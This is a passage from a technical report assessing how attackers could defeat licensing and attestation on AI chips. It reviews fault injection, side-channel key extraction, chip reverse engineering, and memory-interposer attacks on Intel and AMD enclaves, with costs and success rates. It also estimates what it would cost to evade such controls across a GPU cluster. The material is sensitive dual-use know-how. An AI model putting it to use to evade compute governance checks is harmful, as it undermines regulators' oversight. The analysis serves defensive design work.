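Several of these attacks succeeded because a countermeasure relied on a wrong assumption. To detect power faults, the chip read a known value close to each critical setting and rejected the setting if the known value was wrong. The designers assumed that a power fault would corrupt the known value, but the memory could keep returning the last value it had read correctly, which was the known value. The check then passed, and the chip loaded the known value in place of its security settings.

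Before Muench's attack, Raspberry Pi had hardened the code that receives restart commands but not the function that carries them out, because the designers expected any command reaching that function to be clean. Muench worked on the attack for several months and hit many dead ends.

IOActive's attack reads the antifuses directly rather than injecting faults. It uses a laboratory instrument that scans the exposed chip with a beam of charged atoms. The cells sit in pairs, and the image shows only whether at least one cell in a pair holds a 1. If one cell is known to be blank, the image reveals the value of the other. The work was painstaking and expensive, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*. The attack also has a moderate chance of destroying the chip before anything is read.

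Raspberry Pi's remedy is to store each bit alongside its opposite, so that every pair contains exactly one 1 and all pairs look the same. A refined version of the attack might distinguish the two cells in a pair, so Raspberry Pi's *Understanding RP2350's security features* (2025) also recommends giving every device its own keys, which limits the damage to one device.

The revised chip, called A4, arrived in mid-2025. Raspberry Pi made the fixes by changing only some of the wiring layers, which is cheaper than redesigning the transistors. By then, the company had sold more than half a million boards with the RP2350, and the revision does not fix those.

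A4 also had a weakness. In November 2026, *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (Plin, 2026) described a laser attack on it with the glitch detectors at maximum sensitivity. Plin was an intern at Ledger, which makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency. The chip stores eight copies of a "debugging disabled" flag and disables debugging if at least three are set, so corrupting one or two has no effect. However, a single register can override the flags while the chip is running, and it has no such protection. Plin used the laser to change this register, regained debugging access and read out a test secret.

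Once Plin had calibrated the equipment, regaining access took as little as five seconds. But the equipment cost about $250,000, and the attack requires irreversible work on the package to expose the silicon. Plin tested one chip. Plin advises designers to extend the redundancy all the way from the stored rule to the circuit that enforces it.

### Twelve years of the Xbox One

Attackers took a few months to break the RP2350 once there was a public prize for doing so. Microsoft's Xbox One went on sale on 22 November 2013 and remained unbroken until March 2026, when the researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack named Bliss at the RE//verse conference. Hackers had jailbroken the rival PlayStation 4 by 2016, according to Kotaku.

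Bliss targets the boot ROM of a small security processor inside the console's custom AMD chip. Microsoft had kept this code to about 19 kilobytes and reviewed it heavily. The talk's abstract, RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), describes a design meant to withstand several glitches from a persistent attacker. The security processor paused for random lengths of time during start-up. Microsoft had also disabled its debugging connections and confined each part of the code to its own area of memory, so a single hijacked routine could do little damage.

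Gaasedelen needed two voltage glitches to succeed in the same start-up. One stopped the chip from turning on the memory restrictions, and the other made it jump to data he had supplied. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* gives each glitch a success rate of about 1% after tuning, so both would succeed in about one start-up in 10,000. To find settings that worked, he ran campaigns of 100,000 to several million restarts and used the chip's power consumption and other indirect signals to work out what it was doing.

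The search seems to have taken one person about two years. The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*, a blogger's retelling of the talk, reports that Gaasedelen started in early 2024 and had never glitched hardware before. He used AI extensively to write software that simulated parts of the console. In his laboratory, the finished attack succeeds within 1 to 30 minutes.

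Because the flaw is in the boot ROM, Microsoft can't patch it. Schneier (2026) notes in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* that the attack lets an owner run unsigned code at every level of the system. According to Kotaku, it works only on original Xbox One consoles, not on the later Xbox One S and Xbox One X. The CyberSec Guru attributes this to glitch monitors, which Microsoft had enabled by the end of 2014, and to a second processor that shares the security work in later models. Nobody has shown that those models would withstand a similar two-year effort, and Gaasedelen suspects that the logic that reads the monitors may itself be vulnerable to glitching.

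The attack was probably easier than the twelve years suggest, since few people had much to gain from it and Gaasedelen worked largely alone. A state that wanted several thousand AI chips could put a team on the problem from the first day.

### Servers, cars and paid features

In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) broke the security of Nvidia's Tegra X2, a chip used in Tesla's Autopilot and Mercedes-Benz infotainment systems. A voltage glitch re-enabled a bootloader that Nvidia had disabled. This gave them the highest privileges on the chip, its firmware and the keys for decrypting later boot stages. They wrote that manufacturers still seemed to forget countermeasures against an attack known since the early 2000s.

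The same Berlin laboratory attacked server processors. AMD's EPYC processors contain a small security processor that starts first and manages the encryption meant to protect a cloud customer's data from the cloud provider. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), Robert Buhren and colleagues used a voltage glitch to run their own code on this security processor in all three EPYC generations that then offered the encryption. Liu and colleagues list the equipment for a voltage attack on an AMD processor at about $30.

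Buhren and colleagues also extracted the secret keys that the processor uses to sign its attestation reports. Although the attack requires attaching wires to one circuit board, the attacker can then copy the keys and use them on any other machine.

In 2023 a group that included researchers from the same university used this glitch on a Tesla. Recent models have an AMD processor in their infotainment system. Tesla sells some features, such as heated rear seats, as software upgrades for parts already in the car. The glitch let the researchers run their own software, which could switch on features the owner had not paid for. They also extracted the key that identifies the car to Tesla's network. This is a close commercial parallel to a licensed AI chip, since the owner already has the hardware and only a software check prevents its use.

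### How well the countermeasures work

*Detectors* sense the electrical signs of a glitch and reset or halt the chip. Hextree found that the RP2350's detectors, at their most sensitive setting, caught many voltage glitches but missed enough to leave attacks feasible. Raspberry Pi had tuned them for the chip's normal clock speed, and they work less well when the chip runs slowly, as it does during parts of start-up. Muench and colleagues also explain that a local electromagnetic pulse may not reach any of the detectors, which sit at particular points on the chip. After the contest, Raspberry Pi lowered its estimate of how effective the detectors were.

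A detector that only resets the chip leaves the attacker free to try again. If it catches 99% of the glitches that would otherwise succeed, the attacker needs 100 times as many attempts, which may mean an afternoon instead of a few minutes. Having the chip count alarms and permanently disable itself after, say, ten would be much more effective. If each attempt has a one-in-10,000 chance of success, ten attempts succeed about 0.1% of the time. Someone attacking 16,000 chips would unlock about 16 and disable the rest.

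That calculation assumes that the detector notices every failed attempt and the attacker can't cut the power before the chip records the alarm. A faulty power supply in a data centre could also set off enough false alarms to wreck a rack of chips worth millions of dollars, so manufacturers would be reluctant to set the limit as low as ten.

*Random delays* make it harder to predict when the vital instruction will run. If it can run at any of 50 equally likely moments, an attacker who always strikes at the same moment needs about 50 times as many attempts. But the attacker may be able to observe the delay and adjust. Hextree found that measurements of the RP2350 revealed its coprocessor's random delays, and Raspberry Pi now advises customers not to use these delays because they can make an attack easier. The Xbox One had 37 random pauses, by The CyberSec Guru's count, and they slowed Gaasedelen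 down but did not stop him.

In theory, *repeated checks* lower an attacker's odds the most, because the attacker needs several faults and their probabilities multiply. The chip can verify a signature twice, or represent "valid" by a long pattern of bits that a random error is unlikely to produce. These measures slow the chip somewhat. They also depend on the faults being independent, and one power dip may affect two identical checks in the same way. Liu and colleagues report that even having two processor cores check each other only reduces the risk. In the RP2350, the attackers mostly avoided the repeated checks by finding a step that had none.

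### What carries over to a large AI chip

Nobody appears to have published a fault attack on a data-centre AI chip, so estimates have to rely on attacks on smaller devices. High clock speeds offer no protection, and Liu and colleagues cite evidence that faster clocks can make voltage and electromagnetic attacks more successful. Thousands of computing cores do not help much either, because an attacker would target the small processor that handles start-up and licences. The Xbox One and AMD's server processors are also large, complicated chips, and attackers targeted a small security core in each.

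Some of these attacks would be harder on AI chips. A data-centre GPU draws hundreds of watts, and its power supply has components that smooth out sudden changes, so an attacker would struggle to glitch the security core if it shared the main supply. Lasers lose precision as transistors shrink. Liu and colleagues cite experiments that flipped single bits in 45-nanometre memory, with some limitations, but today's AI chips have far smaller features, so a laser spot would cover many transistors at once. That would hinder an attack like Plin's, which depended on changing particular bits, but making a processor skip an instruction requires less precision.

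An attacker targeting a whole cluster also has to repeat the glitch on every chip. Suppose each chip has its own attachment, like the modification chips sold for games consoles, and the glitch takes 30 minutes on average to work after a restart. If 16,000 chips started together, the last would take about five hours on average. That delay would be tolerable for a training run lasting months, unless chips had to restart often.

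The designer can force the attacker to repeat the glitch more often. Petrie suggested tying the licence check to operations that the chip performs frequently. If a check ran once a second and a single failure halted the chip, the attacker would need 86,400 successful glitches in a row to compute for a day. That would be impractical, so the attacker would do better to glitch secure boot once per restart and load firmware without the check. Secure boot is therefore where the designer most needs redundancy, preferably in checks built directly into the circuits.

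A glitch is more dangerous to a licensing scheme if it reveals a reusable secret, such as a firmware decryption key that every chip of a model shares. If each chip has its own attestation key, as AMD's processors do, the attacker must open another machine to extract each additional key.

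## Reading secrets and circuits out of silicon

An attacker with a laboratory can extract a chip's keys and its design. A key, such as the one that signs licence requests, helps the attacker impersonate or unlock that chip. The design, meaning the circuit and the code built permanently into it, is the same in every chip of that type, so an attacker who finds a flaw in it may be able to exploit all of them.

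Much of the public knowledge about both comes from smartcards, which pay-television companies used to control who could watch which channel. Viewers were in a similar position to owners of licensed AI chips, because they had the card at home and might want it to do something the broadcaster had forbidden. Kömmerling and Kuhn (1999), in *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors*, reported that pirates had reverse engineered almost every type of smartcard processor used in European pay-TV since about 1994. The paper divides the attacks into four classes: software attacks, induced faults, eavesdropping on power use and emissions, and *microprobing*, which means touching the circuit itself.

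Microprobing takes hours or weeks in a laboratory and destroys the packaging. The other three attacks leave the card unharmed, and once an attacker has prepared one for a particular type of card, repeating it takes seconds. Kömmerling and Kuhn repeatedly saw pay-TV pirates begin with an expensive study of the silicon, then use what they had learned to develop a cheap attack.

### Guessing a key from power measurements

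The current a chip draws depends slightly on the data it is handling. *Differential Power Analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, 1999) showed how to recover keys from these variations. Sometimes one recording of the current is enough, because the program takes a different path when a key bit is 1 and the difference is visible in the recording. Differential power analysis is for harder cases, where noise hides the effect of any single bit.

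Suppose a chip encrypts messages with a 16-byte key. At one step it combines a byte of the message with a byte of the key and looks up the result in a fixed table. The attacker knows the messages and the table but not the key byte, which has 256 possible values. For each value, the attacker predicts one bit of the table's output in every encryption, sorts the recordings of the chip's power use, called traces, into two groups by that bit, and compares the groups' averages. The readings below are invented.

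| Encryption | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Difference between averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 53 | 48 | 52 | 49 | 54 | 47 | 53 | 48 | |
| Bit, if the guess is right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 53 − 48 = 5 |
| Bit, if the guess is wrong | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50.5 − 50.5 = 0 |

The right guess sorts the traces by a bit the chip really handled, so the piles differ, whereas a wrong guess sorts them more or less at random.

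Real traces are much noisier. If the bit changes the current by 1 unit and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the difference between the averages has a random error of about 20/√*m* after *m* traces. With 100 traces the error is 2 units, too large to see the 1-unit difference. With 10,000 it is 0.2, and the right guess can be identified. The attacker can reuse the same traces for the other 15 bytes, so finding the whole key takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of 2<sup>128</sup>.

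Kocher and colleagues showed a clear result on one smartcard with 1,000 traces, and said a refined version of the attack needed fewer than 15 on most cards. A suitable recording device cost less than $400. The team had extracted keys from almost 50 products.

A designer can shield the chip, add noise or vary the timing. Because of the square root, reducing the signal to a tenth forces the attacker to collect 100 times as many traces, but an attacker who can collect traces indefinitely will still succeed. Kocher and colleagues therefore also recommended changing the key after each use, or limiting the number of times it can be used. A limit would suit chip licensing. A chip that signs one request a week produces only 260 signatures in five years, provided it refuses to sign more often and the owner cannot reset the counter.

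Leaks of this kind still get through professional testing. In 2024 Thomas Roche, of the French security company NinjaLab, recovered signing keys from Infineon security chips, including the one in the YubiKey 5, a popular login device. He used electromagnetic measurements and equipment costing about $11,000. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level security certifications.

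A data-centre GPU's security module would sign a licence request while the rest of the chip was nearly idle, because a chip waiting for a licence is not computing. The computing cores, which draw hundreds of watts when running, would therefore add little noise to the attacker's measurements. An attacker could also place a small antenna right above the module to reduce the noise further.

### Probes on the wires

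A key has to travel from memory to the circuit that uses it, and an attacker can read it on the way. In microprobing, the attacker removes the package and places very fine needles on the chip's internal wires. In *Tamper Resistance*, Anderson and Kuhn (1996) exposed a smartcard processor with $30 worth of pharmacy supplies and left it fully working. Kömmerling and Kuhn priced a complete probing station at tens of thousands of dollars, or less than $10,000 with second-hand parts. They could run the same transaction many times, record a few wires each time and combine the recordings, so they did not need a needle for every wire.

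Needles reach only the wires near the surface. For deeper ones, attackers used a focused ion beam, which can cut a wire a few thousandths of a millimetre below the surface, or drill down to it and deposit new metal. By 1999 a focused ion beam machine cost less than half a million dollars, and many companies rented out time on one for a few hundred dollars an hour. Manufacturers typically blew a fuse to disable a smartcard's factory test circuits, but attackers reconnected the circuits and used them to read out the entire memory.

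Some cards had a defence that made the attackers' work easier. They checked their whole memory for tampering after every reset, which exposed all of its contents, including keys, to the attackers' needles. Other cards had a sensor mesh, a layer of fine wires over the circuit that detects cutting. In some of them, a broken mesh only set a warning flag for the card's software to act on. A common way of reading the memory disabled the part of the processor that ran this software, so it could not respond to the flag.

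Kömmerling and Kuhn saw no really effective short-term protection against a carefully planned ion-beam attack on a smartcard. One reason was that a card has no battery, so it cannot erase anything while the attacker works on it with the power off. An AI accelerator board, however, has room for a battery.

An attacker can photograph some kinds of stored data. In the read-only memory of older smartcards, the presence or absence of a visible feature encoded each bit, and one enthusiast transcribed several kilobytes by hand. Antifuses are harder to read, but IOActive read those on the RP2350 with an ion beam.

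### Keys that the chip does not store

A physically unclonable function (PUF) should defeat this kind of photography, because the key is absent when the power is off. The most common kind uses SRAM, ordinary on-chip memory. Each SRAM cell has two nearly identical halves and settles at 1 or 0 at power-up, depending on which half is slightly stronger. Most cells settle the same way every time.

A few cells are so evenly balanced that they settle differently from one power-up to the next, and one wrong bit would ruin a key, so the chip needs error correction. In a simple version, the factory chooses a secret bit, makes five copies of it and flips each copy whose corresponding cell settled at 1. The chip stores the result, known as *helper data*. At the next power-up, it uses the cells' new values to undo the flips and takes a majority vote. If each cell has a 10% chance of settling differently,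 the vote is wrong 0.9% of the time. A 256-bit key would still come out wrong nearly nine times in ten, so real designs use stronger codes. The helper data can be public because they show which cells differ from each other but not the secret bit, as long as the cells favour neither 1 nor 0.

In *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions* (2013), Clemens Helfmeier and colleagues describe how they made a physical copy of an SRAM PUF. They read a microcontroller's start-up pattern from the faint light its transistors emit, then used an ion beam to alter the memory cells of a second chip so that it started with the same pattern. The microcontroller's features were far larger than those of a modern AI chip. But an attacker who wants an attestation key could stop after reading the pattern, because a laptop can calculate the key from the pattern and the helper data.

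Attackers have defeated another type of PUF without opening the chip. An *arbiter PUF* produces a different output for different inputs instead of one fixed pattern. Each input selects two paths through a row of switches, the chip sends a signal down both at once, and the output is 1 or 0 depending on which signal arrives first. With 64 switches there are 2<sup>64</sup> possible inputs, far too many to record. However, each path's delay is the sum of the delays along it, so about 65 numbers describe the whole device. In 2010 Ulrich Rührmair and colleagues estimated such numbers from a few thousand outputs and predicted the rest with 99% accuracy.

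### From a chip to a circuit diagram

To recover a design, an analyst needs the *netlist*, a list of all the logic gates and the connections between them. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: From Silicon to Netlist and Beyond*, reviewed 187 papers and described five stages for getting one from a chip:

1. Remove the package, then strip the chip one layer at a time.
2. Photograph each layer, usually with an electron microscope.
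3. Join the thousands of small images into one picture per layer, and line up the layers.
4. Identify the wires, transistors and connections in the pictures.
5. Trace the connections to produce the netlist.

The gates in a large chip's netlist are unlabelled, so someone then has to work out which of them form, say, the licence check.

Reverse engineering chips is an old practice. Anderson and Kuhn describe a Cambridge laboratory that reverse engineered Intel's 80386 processor in two weeks, and report that doing this correctly usually took about six specimens of a chip. The 80386 had 275,000 transistors, whereas Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion.

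Published research has fallen behind the industry. Chip makers label each generation of manufacturing process with a length in nanometres, which once measured a feature on the chip but now mostly indicates the order of the generations. Karadağ and colleagues found that most papers dealt with chips from 180 down to 28 nanometres. Only four covered FinFETs, the type of transistor in most of today's AI chips, and none covered the newer type that is replacing it. Fully automatic recognition remains unrealistic, so people still have to correct the results. Published work probably understates what is possible, though, because the equipment can cost millions of dollars and most practical use is in national security and checking supply chains.

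In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) measured how accurately people can read a chip when they already have its layout. They wanted to know whether an inspector could detect a *hardware Trojan*, a malicious change made between the design office and the finished chip. They had four chips and the original design files. They couldn't alter the finished chips, so one team secretly made ten changes to each design file and the other looked for places where the chip and the file differed.

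| Process | Logic cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023), a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells at that size. Better microscopes and a clean room might have prevented the misses.

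In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation on the same images. Their improved method missed none of the original changes, but they also found pairs of cells that look the same and do different things, usually with one giving the opposite output of the other. There were five such pairs at 28 nanometres, one each at 90 and 40, and none at 65. In a simulated processor design, swapping two cells at 28 nanometres gave every program the highest privilege level. A sharper picture of the same features would not reveal these swaps, although more expensive techniques that show the chemical treatment of the silicon might.

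For chip licensing, this hinders inspectors more than attackers. An inspector has to rule out a swap anywhere in the security circuits. A reverse engineer who mistakes one cell for its opposite gets a circuit that behaves oddly in simulation, and can then try the alternative. Designers can avoid the ambiguous cells, which Dorschel and colleagues expect to have little effect on area or speed.

### Looking inside with X-rays

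X-rays can image a chip in three dimensions without stripping its layers. Holler and colleagues (2017), in *High-resolution non-destructive three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits*, used ptychography, in which an X-ray beam moves across the sample in small overlapping steps and a computer combines the scattering patterns into an image. They reached a resolution of 14.6 nanometres and could follow individual wires inside a piece of an Intel processor.

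The same Swiss laboratory reached a resolution of 4 nanometres in 2024, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. The sample came from a commercial chip made with a 7-nanometre process, the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and the images showed individual transistors. The imaging leaves the sample intact, but the method still damages the chip, because the researchers first had to cut out a piece less than 5 micrometres wide. *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (Fattaruso, 2024) reports that collecting the data took 40 hours, which a brighter beam could in theory reduce to one.

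A related technique can scan flat samples without cutting out a piece, but its demonstrated resolution is coarser, at 18.9 nanometres on a 16-nanometre chip. These experiments all used a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that such methods are still too slow for large-scale inspection of chips. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) finds no good option for fast, non-destructive imaging with laboratory machines at resolutions finer than 500 nanometres.

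### AI agents that interpret circuits

Interpreting a netlist used to require months of expert work, and this is the step where AI has reduced that work most. In *HWRE-Bench*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 the layout file, with all internal names removed, of a small arithmetic circuit with about 1,900 gates, designed with a 7-nanometre design kit. In under ten minutes the model extracted the netlist, corrected its own mistake, worked out what the circuit did and wrote a readable description. Its version matched the original's output in every one of more than 250,000 simulated clock cycles.

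The benchmark's main tasks were harder because agents had to find or repair eight planted defects in a circuit of about 2,000 cells. No agent solved any of these tasks every time. They mostly failed by missing defects that showed up only in rare situations, and a useful flaw in a licence check might be equally obscure. Zhou and colleagues also rearranged the circuit to make it more confusing without changing its behaviour. This had no detectable effect on the agents, but four to ten valid runs in each condition were enough to reveal only a large effect.

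*Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026) handles a large netlist by dividing it into small pieces. Separate agents rewrite the pieces in readable form, and a program proves each rewrite is equivalent to the original gates. This worked for 17 of 21 combinations of language model and design, compared with 6 of 21 when a model received the whole netlist at once.

Both projects started from files rather than physical chips, which avoided the problems of dust, damaged layers and ambiguous cells. They are most relevant to an attacker who has stolen a layout from a designer or factory and so doesn't need a microscope.

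### Do small features protect AI chips?

They do make circuit editing harder. Kömmerling and Kuhn's ion beam was 5 to 10 nanometres wide, roughly 100 times finer than the 500 to 1,000 nanometre features on smartcards of the time. The finest wires on a current AI chip are only tens of nanometres apart and lie beneath more than a dozen layers of metal. Newer beams are somewhat finer, but an operator still has far less room for error. Editing also has to be repeated on every chip, so it would be impractical for unlocking 16,000 of them.

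Reading is different because the attacker needs to do it only once and can ignore most of the chip. Puschner and colleagues imaged 0.96 square millimetres of one layer of a 28-nanometre chip in 36 hours. Suppose an AI chip needs images four times as fine in each direction, which take 16 times as long, and the attacker wants 15 layers. One microscope would then need more than 800 years to image a whole H100, which has an area of 814 square millimetres, but only a little over five weeks to image a security core of 0.1 square millimetres (an invented figure). Imaging the same core with X-rays in pieces 5 micrometres wide would take 18 years at 40 hours per piece, or five and a half months at one hour per piece.

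These estimates leave out spoiled samples, the need to correct errors and the difficulty of stripping such thin layers evenly, any of which could add months. The work would probably deter a company evading its own government's rules but might not deter a state, especially since a state could buy dozens of microscopes. The same security core may also appear in a cheaper chip made with an older process, where the attacker can read it more easily.

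Once someone has a chip's netlist, the size of the chip's features no longer matters. If the licence check accepts a malformed licence, or an undocumented test mode skips the check, the flaw is as visible in a modern chip's netlist as in a 1990s smartcard's, and exploiting it may not require a laboratory.

### Designs that stay safe when everyone knows them

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. The principle applies well to chips, because a manufacturer can give each chip a different key and replace a key that leaks, but can't replace a design that is already in a million chips. Hundreds of employees and contractors may also have seen the design files. Anderson and Kuhn thought it imprudent to assume that a chip's design would stay secret.

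The Mifare Classic, a contactless card used for public transport in London and the Netherlands, relied on a secret cipher. In 2008 Karsten Nohl and colleagues polished the chip down layer by layer, photographed it through an ordinary optical microscope and reconstructed the cipher from a few hundred gates. The cipher had a 48-bit key and serious mathematical weaknesses, and other researchers could soon copy cards in seconds. It had stayed secret for over a decade, but that secrecy also prevented outside researchers from examining it, who would have reported the weaknesses before the card was in use around the world.

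AES, the standard cipher mentioned earlier, has been public since it was a candidate in an open competition, and knowing how it works doesn't help anyone find a key. Some chip makers publish hardware designs on the same principle. Caliptra, a root of trust for data-centre chips that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed together, is open source, so an attacker who spent five weeks photographing it would learn little that was not already online. Publishing a design is a risk if nobody reviews it properly, because it saves attackers those five weeks without helping defenders.

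Secrets are safest when they are kept off the chip. A chip needs only the regulator's public key to check a licence. In Petrie's offline licensing scheme, an attacker who reads that key and the chip's device number still cannot write a licence. They would have to replace the public key with their own on every chip. If the key is part of the permanent circuit, replacing it requires circuit editing, which small features make difficult.

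Attestation cannot avoid secrets in this way, because the chip needs a private key to sign with. Giving each chip its own key and limiting how often it signs reduce the risk. Neither measure helps with firmware encrypted under a key that all chips share, so such firmware must remain secure even if attackers can read it.

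## What attacks on secure enclaves have shown

An attacker may be able to get a chip's attestation key without opening the package. In 2025, researchers extracted such keys from secure enclaves (TEEs) on fully updated Intel server processors by attaching equipment to the memory beside the processor. Some schemes for verifying AI workloads depend on such enclaves.

### What a server enclave is for

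*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that a trusted execution environment (TEE) separates three roles: running the chip, securing it and controlling the data. In a typical cloud, the provider runs the server, Intel or AMD secures the processor, and the customer controls the data. The customer's work runs in a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that shares the server with others. A program called the *hypervisor* manages the virtual machines and can normally read everything in them.

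An enclave should prevent the operator from reading the customer's code and data (secrecy) or changing them unnoticed (integrity). It should also let the customer check which software started before sending any data (attestation). Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, while Intel's older SGX protects individual programs.

Cloud customers use secure enclaves mostly to hide data from the operator, but a regulator would use them to get a true report about the operator's own work. An operator who can forge that report can deceive the regulator, even if the enclave still keeps everyone's data secret.

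### Two gaps in the memory encryption

A server's main memory sits on separate modules outside the processor, so the processor encrypts what it writes there. In current server enclaves this encryption is *deterministic*, which means the same data written to the same address gives the same ciphertext until the key changes. The values below are invented.

| Write | Address | Data | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
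| 1 | A | 0 | 7C |
| 2 | A | 1 | E1 |
| 3 | A | 0 | 7C |
| 4 | B | 0 | 39 |

Someone watching the memory can see that the first and third writes contain the same data. If they also know what the program wrote the first two times, they can work out that 7C at address A means 0 and E1 means 1. They can then read everything the program writes to that address, as long as it writes only those two values.

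Real memory blocks have too many possible values to list. But a program that signs a message often reads a secret number a few bits at a time and uses each group to pick an entry from a short table. If each group has four bits, the table has only 16 entries. An attacker who can recognise the ciphertext of each entry can recover the secret number and calculate the signing key from it.

The same data encrypts to different ciphertext at different memory addresses. This makes it harder to build a dictionary matching ciphertexts to data, but not always hard enough to prevent an attack. In *Heracles*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025) made an AMD processor re-encrypt a virtual machine's data at addresses they chose, and used the resulting ciphertexts to recover cryptographic keys and passwords.

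The other gap is that nothing guarantees *freshness*, meaning that the data in memory is the latest version. If a chip stores the hours left on its licence in encrypted memory, an attacker who blocks a write could leave the old, higher number in place.

| Event | Ciphertext in memory | Hours the chip reads back |
|---|---|---|
| The chip writes "100 hours" | 5A | 100 |
| The chip writes "40 hours", and the write arrives | C3 | 40 |
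| The chip writes "40 hours", but the attacker blocks the write | 5A | 100 |

5A decrypts correctly because the processor produced it, so the chip has no sign that anything is wrong. An attacker who blocked every update could run the chip forever on a 100-hour licence.

A processor can provide freshness by attaching a version number and a check value to each block. An attacker might restore an old block along with its old version number, so the version numbers need protection too. Designers usually arrange the checks in a tree and keep the top of it inside the processor, where an attacker can't replace it. If every 64-byte block needs an 8-byte version number and an 8-byte check value, these take up space equal to a quarter of the protected memory, before counting the rest of the tree. That is 128 megabytes for a 512-megabyte enclave and 256 gigabytes for a one-terabyte enclave. The processor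 also spends time fetching and checking these values.

Intel once favoured security in this trade-off. The version of SGX for personal computers varied its encryption with every write, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026), but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Intel gave up these protections in the server version as it raised the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Intel has said that it can't change the memory encryption engine with a microcode update, so existing processors will keep the weakness.

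### Attacks from the memory slot

An attacker can reach the ciphertext with an *interposer*, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) reports that earlier research put the cost of a suitable set-up at around $170,000. Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks that cost a tiny fraction of that.

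Battering RAM, published in September 2025, defeated Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4, the previous generation of memory. The interposer cost less than €50, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where some of the researchers work. The group had already broken AMD's enclave in 2024 with BadRAM, using equipment that cost $10, SecurityWeek reports. Intel and AMD responded with fixes that check memory at start-up, but the new interposer behaves normally until those checks are over and then begins redirecting data (The Hacker News, 2025). The processor relied on memory that had passed the checks to keep working properly afterwards. Without freshness, it could not detect old data that the attackers put back, and on Intel machines they could read and change the memory that SGX should protect. KU Leuven says that the attack leaves no trace, which is a problem for any scheme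 that relies on inspectors to find evidence of tampering.

WireTap, an attack published at about the same time by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observed memory traffic. It exploited deterministic encryption to extract an attestation key from Intel SGX, also on DDR4, using second-hand electronics that cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The extraction took less than 45 minutes. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, the researchers used a forged attestation to join the test version of a blockchain network called Secret and obtained a secret that its members share.

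In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues from the same two universities published TEE.fail, which extended the listening attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers, still for under $1,000. They extracted a key from an Intel machine that Intel's attestation service rated as fully up to date. With this key, they could sign false reports for both SGX and TDX on any computer.

The attack also worked on AMD's newest server processors, which have an option called *ciphertext hiding* that stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory. The option restricts only software, so it didn't stop a device attached to the memory module from reading the ciphertext. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, even though its signing code is designed to take the same time whatever the key. That design prevents timing leaks but not repeated ciphertexts.

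The researchers also took the master key of the Secret network directly from one member's enclave. Every member that validates transactions holds the same key, so breaking one machine exposed the whole network.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) went beyond observing DDR5 memory traffic. It used an interposer that drops selected writes, as in the licence example above. The parts cost $159 when the researchers built ten, not counting labour or development. The device runs at the memory's full speed, whereas earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which an observer might have noticed. An attacker needs physical access only once, for a few minutes, and can do the rest with software if they control the server.

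On Intel TDX, trusted firmware clears certain tables and then uses them without checking that they are empty. De Meulemeester and colleagues could drop the writes that clear the tables, leave contents they had chosen in them, and so gain access to any part of memory. In one test, they switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode and copied out its data. In another, they launched their own virtual machine and replaced the record of its software with that of a legitimate program. Intel's firmware then signed a valid report stating that the machine was running the legitimate program.

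Intel offers a stronger mode called *cryptographic integrity*, which would have stopped the first of these tests but not the second. The mode prevents tampering between virtual machines with different keys, but an attacker can forge a report about their own virtual machine without crossing that boundary. The mode therefore helps protect a cloud customer from a dishonest operator but does little for a regulator, who has to worry about an owner running one program while attesting to another.

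The cost would hardly deter that owner. If a rule about AI workloads relied on a CPU enclave in every server, a 16,000-GPU cluster with eight GPUs per server would need 2,000 interposers, or $318,000 in parts. That is less than 0.1% of what the GPUs cost, assuming $30,000 each. An owner who extracted one signing key might need only one interposer, at least until Intel revoked the key.

### When software is enough

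Researchers have also broken AMD's enclaves without attaching anything to the memory. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (November 2026) reported two such attacks.

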